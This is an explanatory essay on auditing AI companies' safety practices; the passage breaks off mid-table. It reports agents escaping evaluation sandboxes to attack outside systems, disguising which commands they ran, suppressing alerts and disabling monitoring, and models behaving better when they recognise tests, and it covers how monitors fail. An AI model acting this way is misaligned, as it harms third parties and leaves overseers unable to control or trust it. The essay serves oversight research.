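The Model Documentation Form has a narrower purpose. It is part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers use the form to record facts such as a model's release date, size, architecture, permitted uses, training data and energy consumption. Some of this information is for regulators and some is for businesses that want to build products on the model. Without the form, those businesses depend on whatever the developer chooses to tell them. With it, they can easily spot missing information.

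The Model Documentation Form isn't a yes/no form, and it has no section on dangerous capabilities. The Code covers severe risks in a separate chapter on safety and security, under which developers of the most capable models write a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. A completed form is therefore no evidence that a model is safe, and it wasn't meant to be. One entry could still be very useful to a safety auditor. Where possible, the developer gives evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the model's file). An auditor with access to the files could use it to check whether the company released the same model it tested.

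### The nine questions at OpenAI

Illinois's governor signed the Act on July 6, 2026, according to Hunton, a law firm. Five days later, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. No company had to follow the Act's rules on frameworks at the time, but OpenAI has since published enough about its safeguards for a reasonable guess at how it would have answered the nine questions in June.

OpenAI could have answered "yes" on mitigations. It reports that its public products had several layers of protection, and that it was already monitoring many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. The monitoring system checks a model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works) for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had also tested the isolated environment in which the hacking evaluations ran. But neither the monitoring nor the protections from its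 public products covered those evaluations.

An auditor might have exposed that gap by asking for a list of every activity in which a model could use tools, with the safeguards that applied to each. The evaluations would have stood out on that list, though this may only be clear in hindsight. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

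OpenAI had a legitimate reason to reduce the safeguards, since a fair test needs a model that doesn't refuse. An auditor who saw "reduced safeguards" on the list would therefore also have needed to ask what would protect everyone else during the test. OpenAI also used the evaluations to help assess its models' capabilities, so an honest "yes" to the question about thresholds would have rested partly on the activity that led to the attack.

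Incident response would probably have been another "yes", since OpenAI had a response plan and staff on call. In late May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent communicating through an unapproved channel. On June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents' activity. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident over related activity, made repairs and resumed its hacking evaluations. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response didn't know about the agents' unapproved channel or understand its significance.

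A better question would have been what happened to the last five alerts about an agent's behaviour. For each one, the auditor could have asked who saw it, who else they told, and whether anyone present had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor can check that rule with a checklist by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the pause.

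The question about third-party evaluation would have given little protection, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research only, and an outside firm that tests models before their release would have had no reason to see it. Someone who judged OpenAI by ChatGPT could have made all four of the errors that Brundage and colleagues describe. They would have missed the internal model and the reduced safeguards, and they would have had no reason to consider what separate agents could do together. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unapproved channel, about 700 of which joined the attack. The attack damaged OpenAI's research systems and other companies, but did not affect OpenAI's products or customer data.

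Most of this account of the safeguards comes from OpenAI itself. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt says the scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before its publication, so their work doesn't confirm the hundredfold figure or the account of who missed which warning.

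In about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The examples were small and easy to notice, and Greenblatt reports no sign that agents managed to alter the original transcripts. Still, an auditor who marks "the company logs its agents' actions" as met should also find out whether the agents can write to the logs.

### Anthropic, Meta and the count of incidents

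Other companies had similar trouble. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Evidently some of the tests weren't properly isolated from the outside world.

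Anthropic could probably have answered "yes" on thresholds, since hacking tests are one way to assess dangerous capabilities. A company that hires an outside firm to run such a test can also answer "yes" on third-party evaluation, but each outside test adds another environment that somebody must set up correctly. The revealing question would have been who confirmed, before each test began, that the model could reach only its intended targets, and how.

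A checklist might work well for this problem if the people setting up a test know the step but sometimes forget it, as the surgical teams did. A short list that engineers complete before every test could prevent some of these incidents. An annual audit form with an item on whether the company "conducts evaluations safely" would be much less likely to prevent them.

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. METR has collected 44 cases of large developers' agents working against what their users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track these incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

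California gave a much larger number when it sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The two totals may differ because METR and OpenAI counted different things. Either way, "does the company keep an incident log?" is a poor question unless the auditor also finds out what goes into the log.

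More broadly, the suit by Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also says OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, an auditor could correctly answer "yes" to "the company monitors its agents", and an agent could disable that monitoring an hour later. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports the company has produced since July. No court has ruled on any of the state's claims.

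### The trouble with hindsight

Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The warnings in May and June support that claim, and it may turn out to be right. But the right question is easy to pick out once everyone knows what went wrong. An auditor visiting OpenAI in June would have had hundreds of reasonable questions and limited time to ask them.

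Even an auditor who asked why no monitoring covered the hacking evaluations might have missed the problem. OpenAI could have replied that the evaluations ran in an isolated environment that it had already tested. A sensible specialist might have accepted this, because the weaknesses that the agents later used to escape were still unknown. A more suspicious specialist might have asked to attack the environment first, and might or might not have found a way out.

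OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is for the system as of late August, after OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors for a review of past activity. It may therefore overstate what the monitoring available in July could detect.

The investigation after the attack also suggests how hard an audit beforehand would have been. The investigators knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, while an auditor in June would have had no known attack to work back from. Even so, the investigators, who had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, returned twice, first to clarify how OpenAI had put together the data and then to examine a more complete set. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and METR describes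 those agents as often unreliable.

Nothing published so far shows that an expert audit would have caught the problems at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Anthropic had outside experts from METR attack part of its agent monitoring for three weeks in March, and its misconfigured evaluations date back to April. METR was testing a different safeguard, so it can hardly be blamed for not preventing them. But in April Anthropic could have answered "yes" when asked whether outside experts had tested its safeguards, and a reader of the form wouldn't have known which ones they hadn't tested.

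## What a passed checklist is worth, and how false assurance arises

The probability that an AI company has a serious safety gap despite passing an audit depends on how likely a gap was before the audit, how often the audit catches a gap that exists, and how often it reports one that doesn't. Nobody appears to have measured any of these for a frontier AI company, so every input in the calculation below is invented, but the calculation still shows how a pass can carry almost no information.

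### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have a serious gap. A trained checklist user reports a problem at 20 percent of those 300 and raises a false alarm at 10 percent of the other 700. An untrained person, who marks "yes" unless something is obviously wrong, reports a problem at 5 percent of the companies with a gap and raises a false alarm at 2 percent of the others. A team of experts reports a problem at 70 percent of the companies with a gap and raises a false alarm at 10 percent of the others.

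The trained checklist user catches 60 of the 300 companies with a gap and passes the other 240. The same person passes 630 of the 700 sound companies, which makes 870 passes in total. The chance that a company has a gap after passing is therefore 240/870, or about 28 percent, compared with 30 percent among all 1,000 companies.

In general, let p be the chance of a gap before the audit, d the audit's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Then:

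chance of a gap after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table gives the result for several values of p.

| Chance of a gap before the audit | After the untrained person's pass | After the trained checklist user's pass | After the experts' pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 29% | 28% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 49% | 47% | 25% |
| 70% | 69% | 67% | 44% |

The trained checklist user catches four times as many gaps as the untrained person, yet their passes are worth nearly the same. The value of a pass depends on the share of gaps the auditor would have missed, which is 80 percent for the trained user and 95 percent for the untrained person. Adding more untrained auditors doesn't help much either. About 35 of them would have to pass the company independently to lower the chance of a gap as much as one pass from the experts. In practice they wouldn't be independent,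 because they would all read the same list and miss the same things.

The starting estimate matters as much as the audit method. Someone who has good reason to distrust a company, and starts with a 70 percent chance that it has a gap, should still put the chance at nearly 50 percent after experts pass it. The break-ins during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest that a starting estimate of 30 percent is too low for at least one kind of gap.

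In this example, a failed audit is more informative than a passed one, even if the auditor is untrained. When the untrained person reports a problem, the chance of a gap rises from 30 to 52 percent, because someone who marks "yes" by default will mark "no" only when something is plainly missing. When the experts report a problem, the chance rises to 75 percent.

The calculation treats an audit as a single verdict and all gaps as equally hard to find. In a real company, the gaps an audit misses will mostly be the ones that are hard to find, and someone may have hidden a few of them.

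### What the reader believes

False assurance is the difference between the chance of a serious gap that people infer from a pass and the chance shown in the table. Suppose a customer takes a pass to mean that the chance has fallen from 30 percent to 5 percent. The customer underestimates the chance by 7.5 percentage points if the experts did the audit, and by 24 points if the untrained person did. A customer who knew how the untrained person worked, and still put the chance at 29 percent after the pass, would have no false assurance.

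A checklist can give false assurance even when every answer on it is correct. An expert audit can too, if readers take the experts' pass as proof of safety. Readers can't easily tell how much a pass is worth, because both audits use the same word and a press release is unlikely to include the detection rate.

Apollo Research says false confidence could arise because auditors and developers honestly misjudge how much a test can establish, or because a developer deliberately uses an audit as cover. The honest mistake is easy to make with AI models, because most tests only examine how a model behaves. An auditor who gets a model to write working instructions for a weapon has shown that the model can do it, but if the auditor tries for a week and fails, the model may still be able to do it for someone who asks differently.

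### How untrained people miss gaps

The untrained person's 5 percent detection rate is invented, but there is evidence on how people without much incentive or expertise complete a safety form. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that American cities and states send to companies selling them AI products. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who had filled them in or used them.

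Of the 39 companies, 22 received the lowest of three possible scores on training data because they gave little or no relevant information, and 21 reported no performance results. The companies did much better at describing what their products were for.

Some answers were stock text that would fit almost any product, such as a claim that a model had learned from "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". An employee at a frontier AI company who has to fill in a long template quickly will similarly be tempted to paste in text from the company's published safety framework. If the template asks how the company protects its model weights, for example, the employee can copy the framework's paragraph on that topic, which repeats the company's promise without adding evidence that anyone kept it.

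Other companies read the questions too literally. The form asks how a company measures performance and what the current results are. Of the 21 companies that gave no results, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Another company answered the performance question by reporting that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. That may be true and useful to customers, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the reports are correct.

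People who have never seen a good test report may not notice when an answer lacks detail. One company claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A specialist would ask which questions the company used, who decided which answers were correct, and how a simpler product would have scored. A non-specialist might see a high number and move on, as most of Nielsen's students did with the telephone menu. The coalition of governments behind the FactSheet mainly checks whether companies completed the form, rather than whether their answers are accurate.

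Even a person who knows what to ask for may not be able to get it. Companies told Kuehnert and colleagues that they held back technical details because competitors could obtain the forms through public-records requests. Some had built their products on another company's model and couldn't get the details themselves. A junior compliance officer at a frontier developer can ask the research team for the logs of a dangerous-capability test, but can't delay a launch until the team hands them over.

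The last weakness is that the people under examination supply the answers. The FactSheet has this weakness by design, since sellers describe their own products, and many sellers treated it as a chance to advertise. The same thing can happen less openly inside an AI company. For example, the person completing the template may not know whether the monitoring works and may rely on the head of monitoring's word that it does.

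Training would fix some of these faults. A few days studying good and bad test reports would teach most people to distrust an accuracy figure that no test supports. But training can't give a junior employee the authority to demand the logs, and it can't make the head of monitoring impartial.

Practitioners who work on AI compliance with hospitals and police forces tell similar stories about safety staff who know a lot about AI but little about regulation, and about others who lack the power to do the job. These accounts are anecdotal. The FactSheet study is better evidence, but neither source concerns frontier developers. All nine people interviewed on the companies' side worked for firms with no more than 200 staff. The companies also knew that the public might read their answers, so an auditor who promises confidentiality should get fuller ones. The study measures how much the companies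 disclosed, so it can't show how many safety problems the forms missed.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to design changes the manufacturers made between about 1969 and 1989.

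British military rules had required a safety case for such aircraft since 2002, and the Nimrod had one. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The hot pipe was among them. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

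The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project. Its team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and marked the hot pipe "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that they had graded an explosion there "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

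The companies involved had plenty of aerospace engineers, who should have been able to recognise the danger of putting fuel near a pipe at 400 degrees. But the inquiry found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so the work became a paperwork exercise. In the terms of the calculation above, the people involved had put the chance of a gap near zero before they started. They then had little reason to look hard, which lowered their chance of finding one, so an audit signed by experts may still have a lower detection rate than an expert audit should.

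A simple checklist might have helped in 2004. If the form for accepting the work had included a question about how many hazards were still open, and someone had counted them in the reports, the answer would have been obvious. That question would have been useless a little later, after the ministry's team had marked the hot pipe "Tolerable", when someone needed to ask why it was tolerable.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote some of them, and secretaries at the consultants' offices prepared others. The documents were long, partly to justify the bill, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to examine how the documents had been produced rather than whether they were right. He notes that a former railway inspector made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the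 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

These findings concern failures and were made in hindsight. Public inquiries don't examine the safety cases that worked, for example by leading an engineer to move a pipe, so nobody can tell from Nimrod how often the method works. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted them shorter, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers rather than argue that there were none.

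### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer comparison, because it concerns audits of AI. Since July 2023, it has required an annual independent audit of certain software that employers use to choose among job applicants. The auditor compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, for example, the ratio is 0.8. American regulators conventionally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

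In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't conclude that the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision, so if two employers use identical software but one gives its score less weight, only the other may need an audit.

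Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this doesn't establish that hiring software in New York is mostly fair, because employers with bad results may have withheld them. Although the law sets no minimum ratio, publishing a low one could invite a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues list withholding as one possible explanation for the missing reports, along with innocent ones, such as an employer not using the software at all.

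Even a good audit is less informative if the company can withhold a bad result. The expert team in the calculation above misses 30 percent of gaps. If a company with a gap can commission two such audits, independent of each other, and publish whichever it prefers, it has a 51 percent chance of getting at least one pass. The chance of a gap after a published pass then rises from 12.5 to 18 percent, although the experts are as accurate as before. To judge what a pass is worth, a reader therefore also needs to know whether the company could have withheld a failing result.

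According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Auditors can leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the choice. Because the required audit covers only sex and ethnicity, even a perfect result wouldn't show how the software treats older or disabled applicants.

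New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's compliance reviews as inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. If all 17 were real violations and there were no others, the department had found about 6 percent of them.

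That is close to the untrained person's invented 5 percent, but only by coincidence. It is also a rare case of two groups reviewing the same companies and getting very different results. The comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the state auditors knew they were checking someone else's work and may have spent longer on it. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), gives a more specific explanation, which is that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI or hadn't published an audit. Any reviewer who relies on what companies choose to disclose will have the same trouble. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

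### Whether a weak audit is better than none

In the imaginary example, the untrained person catches 15 of the 300 gaps. If the companies fix those 15 and nothing else changes, the audit has done some good. Apollo Research, which audits AI systems and so has an interest in the conclusion, likewise argues that audits in general needn't catch everything, because finding some flaws already reduces the risk.

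This argument assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose the companies' customers also do their own security reviews, which catch 20 percent of gaps, or 60 of the 300. If the reviews and the untrained audit miss different things, together they catch 72. But some customers will see the pass and skip their own review to save money. If they skip it for more than about a fifth of the companies that passed, the total falls below 60, and the companies would have been safer without the audit. This is less of a problem for an expert audit, which catches 210 gaps by itself and would be worth having even if every customer stopped checking.

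A pass can also encourage a company to take risks, such as releasing a model sooner or giving it access to more tools. The untrained audit removes 5 percent of the gaps, but that benefit disappears if the pass leads companies to act in ways that make each remaining gap a little over 5 percent more harmful on average. In general, this happens when the harm from each remaining gap rises by d/(1 − d), where d is the share of gaps the audit removes. That is 25 percent for the trained checklist user and 233 percent for the experts. So an audit with a low detection rate is safe to use only if almost no company takes more risks because it passed.

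Laws can encourage people to act on false assurance. Under some proposals, a developer certified by a licensed private auditor would gain partial protection from liability. In the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that auditors competing for customers would offer the minimum checks the government allowed, and compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. If he is right, developers would receive legal protection for passing an audit that shows very little about their safety. They would then have less reason to spend money on safety than if nobody had audited them. Apollo Research raises the related worry that developers may do less safety work of their own because they expect auditors to catch the problems.

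Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the Nimrod safety case as a source of false security that also diverted resources from managing the aircraft's safety. Still, the safety case looks more like a wasted opportunity than a cause of the fire. The Nimrod had flown for decades before the rules required one, with the same hot pipe for most of that time, and it would probably have kept flying without one. The safety case would be more to blame if the air force had been ready to ground the fleet and had decided against it because of the assessment. An AI company's decision does depend on an assessment if a rule bars it from releasing a model until it has passed an audit. Such a rule makes a good audit much more valuable and a bad one much more dangerous.

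New York's law is probably better than nothing. Federal discrimination law still applies to employers who publish an audit, so a good ratio gives them little extra freedom. The public also has 18 reports that it might not otherwise have seen. But Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

Templates are easier to defend as records than by the number of gaps they catch. A completed template shows what the company claimed and when, which becomes valuable if something goes wrong. It can also name the person responsible for each safeguard, and plain omissions show up as blanks. Even the Nimrod paperwork presumably made it easier to identify the eight people at BAE Systems, the ministry and QinetiQ whom the inquiry held primarily responsible for the safety case's failure.

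The FactSheet study supports this defence. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the forms were poor evidence of quality but useful for starting conversations. When a company writes that it deals with bias through "a mandatory human review process", a city can ask who the reviewers are and what they look at. One city employee recalled a company that gave frank but imperfect answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. If an auditor treats every imperfect answer as a failure, companies may give more polished but less informative answers the next year.

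None of these benefits requires anyone to declare a pass. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition behind the FactSheet not to base its quality certification on the form alone. An AI company that can afford only a template could publish the completed form, leaving unanswered items blank and giving no verdict. Its customers would learn who is responsible for what and where the company has no answer, and they would have less reason to cancel their own checks.

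## Carrying out an expert audit, step by step

Expert audits of AI companies have no settled procedure. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard sequence: scoping and access, gathering and checking evidence, reporting, and continued monitoring.

As a hypothetical example, a company uses AI agents to write code and run experiments internally, and a second AI system, the monitor, reads what they do. The company claims that the monitor flags 95 percent of the agents' attempts to disable a safeguard, and that no new model starts work inside the company until the monitor has passed a test on that model.

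### Claims, scope and access

First, the auditor and the company write down the claims in a form that evidence could contradict. The 95 percent figure meets this standard once both sides agree on what counts as an attempt to disable a safeguard, but "We monitor our agents responsibly" is too vague for any result to refute.

The auditor then needs criteria, which can come from the company's own commitments or from outside standards. The company can hardly dispute its own commitments, but it may dispute whether a practice is standard in the industry. An auditor can use both, and report separately on whether the company kept its commitments and whether those commitments were good enough. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, as many scientists do. If the company keeps rewording a claim after testing has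 begun, it may be fitting the claim to the results.

A narrow scope lets a small team examine one thing properly and makes the results easier to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to many agents introduces many more sources of variation. But a narrow scope also makes it easy to mistake part of the company for the whole. A reasonable compromise is to list everything and examine a few items in depth. At the invented company, the auditor would ask for a list of every place where agents run, mark the ones the monitor covers, and start with the most powerful agents it doesn't cover. The contract should let the auditor change the scope when something unexpected turns up, and set aside paid time for that. The auditor should worry if the company wants to exclude the activities behind its recent incidents.

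The parties also have to agree on access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal calculations, so the auditor can also retrain the model or look for things its answers don't reveal. Gray-box access falls in between. To audit a company, the auditor also needs records, source code and conversations with staff. METR wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

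Companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its own agents. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site, and they used its devices, which never left the premises. Precautions like these probably don't hinder an auditor much.

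Short deadlines do more damage. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. The auditor also needs some secrecy, because a company that can watch the tests can prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe, and a promise from the company not to train models on the auditor's questions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as auditors in other fields do.

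### Records, tests and versions

The auditor should ask for a list of all the records before asking for any of them. Otherwise the company chooses the sample and will probably send its best-organised files, even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone. From the full list, the auditor can draw some records at random and pick others because they look risky. Hand-picked records may uncover a serious problem sooner, but only a random sample says much about the records the auditor didn't read. If a share q of a large set of records is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one faulty record is:

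1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If staff skipped the monitor test for 5 percent of new model versions, a sample of 20 versions would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one untested version, and a sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance.

AI agents produce far more records than people can read. An auditor who has AI read them, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, should check a random sample of the AI's work by hand, including records the AI judged harmless. The auditor should also check when the company created each document, because a policy written in the week after the auditor asked for it isn't evidence of how people worked before.

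Next, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests. Repeating them can't show that the company tested the wrong thing, so the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirming a developer's work from assessing its robustness, in which outsiders use their own methods. An auditor with time for only one should repeat the company's tests if the company's decision depended on a close result, and design new tests if the existing ones look too narrow.

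Twenty trials may be too few to test a company's claim. Suppose the company says its monitor catches 95 percent of attempts to disable a safeguard, and the auditor stages 20 attempts, of which the monitor flags 17, or 85 percent. A monitor that catches 95 percent would flag 17 or fewer about 8 percent of the time. If the auditor stages 200 attempts and the monitor flags only 176, a 95 percent monitor would do that badly less than one time in a thousand. If the auditor used the same kinds of attempt as the company, the claim is then almost certainly wrong. If the auditor invented new kinds, the claim may be true of the company's own test but still poorly predict what the monitor will catch.

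Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to see how they act when they think nobody is watching. New tests should therefore look like ordinary work, and the auditor should compare the results with logs of the agents' daily work. If the agents behave perfectly in every test but the logs show them trying to disable safeguards, the auditor should trust the logs.

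All of this evidence is about the versions the auditor examined, so the auditor has to confirm that the company is using those versions. A cryptographic hash can show that two model files are identical, but not that they run with the same filters, instructions and tools. It makes sense to also send the same prompts to the examined system and the one in use, and compare the statistical patterns in their answers. This doesn't require access to the files and can reveal changes outside the model, but it may miss small changes. At the invented company, the auditor would also check the monitor's settings, because the company might test a monitor that reads every action and then run one that reads only every tenth action to save money. It is a bad sign if nobody at the company can say which version is running today.

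### Interviews and the trail of one decision

The auditor should interview people at several levels, since executives may know only the policy and engineers may know only their own part of the work. At the invented company, the auditor would interview the executive who approves new models, the head of monitoring, the engineers who answer alerts at night, and a daily user of the agents who finds the monitor a nuisance.

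The auditor should choose at least some of the interviewees and see them without their managers. Companies like to approve the interviewees, partly to protect secrets, but if the company picks everyone, the auditor is less likely to meet someone who would raise an issue nobody thought to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers see what they have missed.

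People will speak more freely if the auditor promises not to name them, though the auditor then needs records to back up what they say. If people in different jobs use identical phrases, they may have rehearsed. If a manager and an engineer describe the same procedure differently, practice probably differs from policy.

The auditor then picks one release decision and follows it from the first test result to the final signature, much as financial auditors follow a single transaction in a walkthrough. The auditor can trace a worrying result forwards to see whether somebody lost it or softened it before it reached the person who signed. It is quicker to start at the signature and work backwards, which shows what that person had read.

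Suppose the monitor flagged only 88 percent of a new model's attempts in the company's own test. The testing team's summary might call this "slightly below target", and the slide for the executives might read "monitor test complete". Both descriptions are arguably true, but the person who signs wouldn't know that the monitor had missed its target. A signature dated before the final results is a clearer sign of trouble.

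One decision can't show how often this happens. The auditor should probably choose a release that the company had to rush, since people are most likely to take shortcuts then, and should tell readers the reason for this choice.

### Challenging the argument and reporting

If the company has a safety case, the auditor should now have enough evidence to challenge it. The auditor can accept the test results and look for bad reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviewers who trace each step from the evidence to the claim and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. This takes fairly few resources and mostly requires documents. The auditor can also test the assumptions, starting with the one whose failure would do the most damage. At the invented company, that is probably the assumption that the monitor sees everything the agents do, because it can't flag actions it doesn't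 see. According to CNA, METR and Redwood found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

An auditor who keeps suggesting repairs to a company's argument until it holds has helped write it and is no longer in a good position to judge it. Suggesting repairs is natural, because auditors will often see how to fix a weak argument.

The company should then have a chance to correct errors of fact. If it sees the whole draft, it will catch more errors, but it may also try to bargain over the conclusions. It is bargaining if most of its corrections are to adjectives. Showing it only the factual passages avoids this, but the company may then miss an error that depends on context. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record.

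A good way to handle revisions is to publish a separate review of each version, so readers can see what the auditor thought before the company changed the text. METR (2026) did this in March 2026 for the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to state the audit's scope and what it left out, including anything the company refused to show. The report should also give the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and the recommendations. The company's board should receive the full report. The public may get a redacted version or a summary, because the full report could reveal trade secrets or unfixed weaknesses.

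Readers can cope with redactions better if they know how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the start that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers got much less from the summer exercise at OpenAI, which received a 61-page report while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions independently.

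Finally, the auditor lists the events after which the conclusion would no longer be valid. A fixed expiry date is simple, but the company could change the system the day after the audit. At the invented company, sensible events would be a new model, a new tool for the agents, a change in the monitor's settings or a serious incident. If the list is too long, the conclusion will expire constantly, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and using software to watch for changes in settings. All of this depends on somebody at the company having the job of telling the auditor about changes.

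The OpenAI exercise shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they hadn't verified the fixes.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The table compares the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

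| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Can't detect | Expected to be ready | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Already in January 2026 | $300,000–$600,000 |
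| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records, interviews | Negligence; departures from policy in the areas examined; selective use of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
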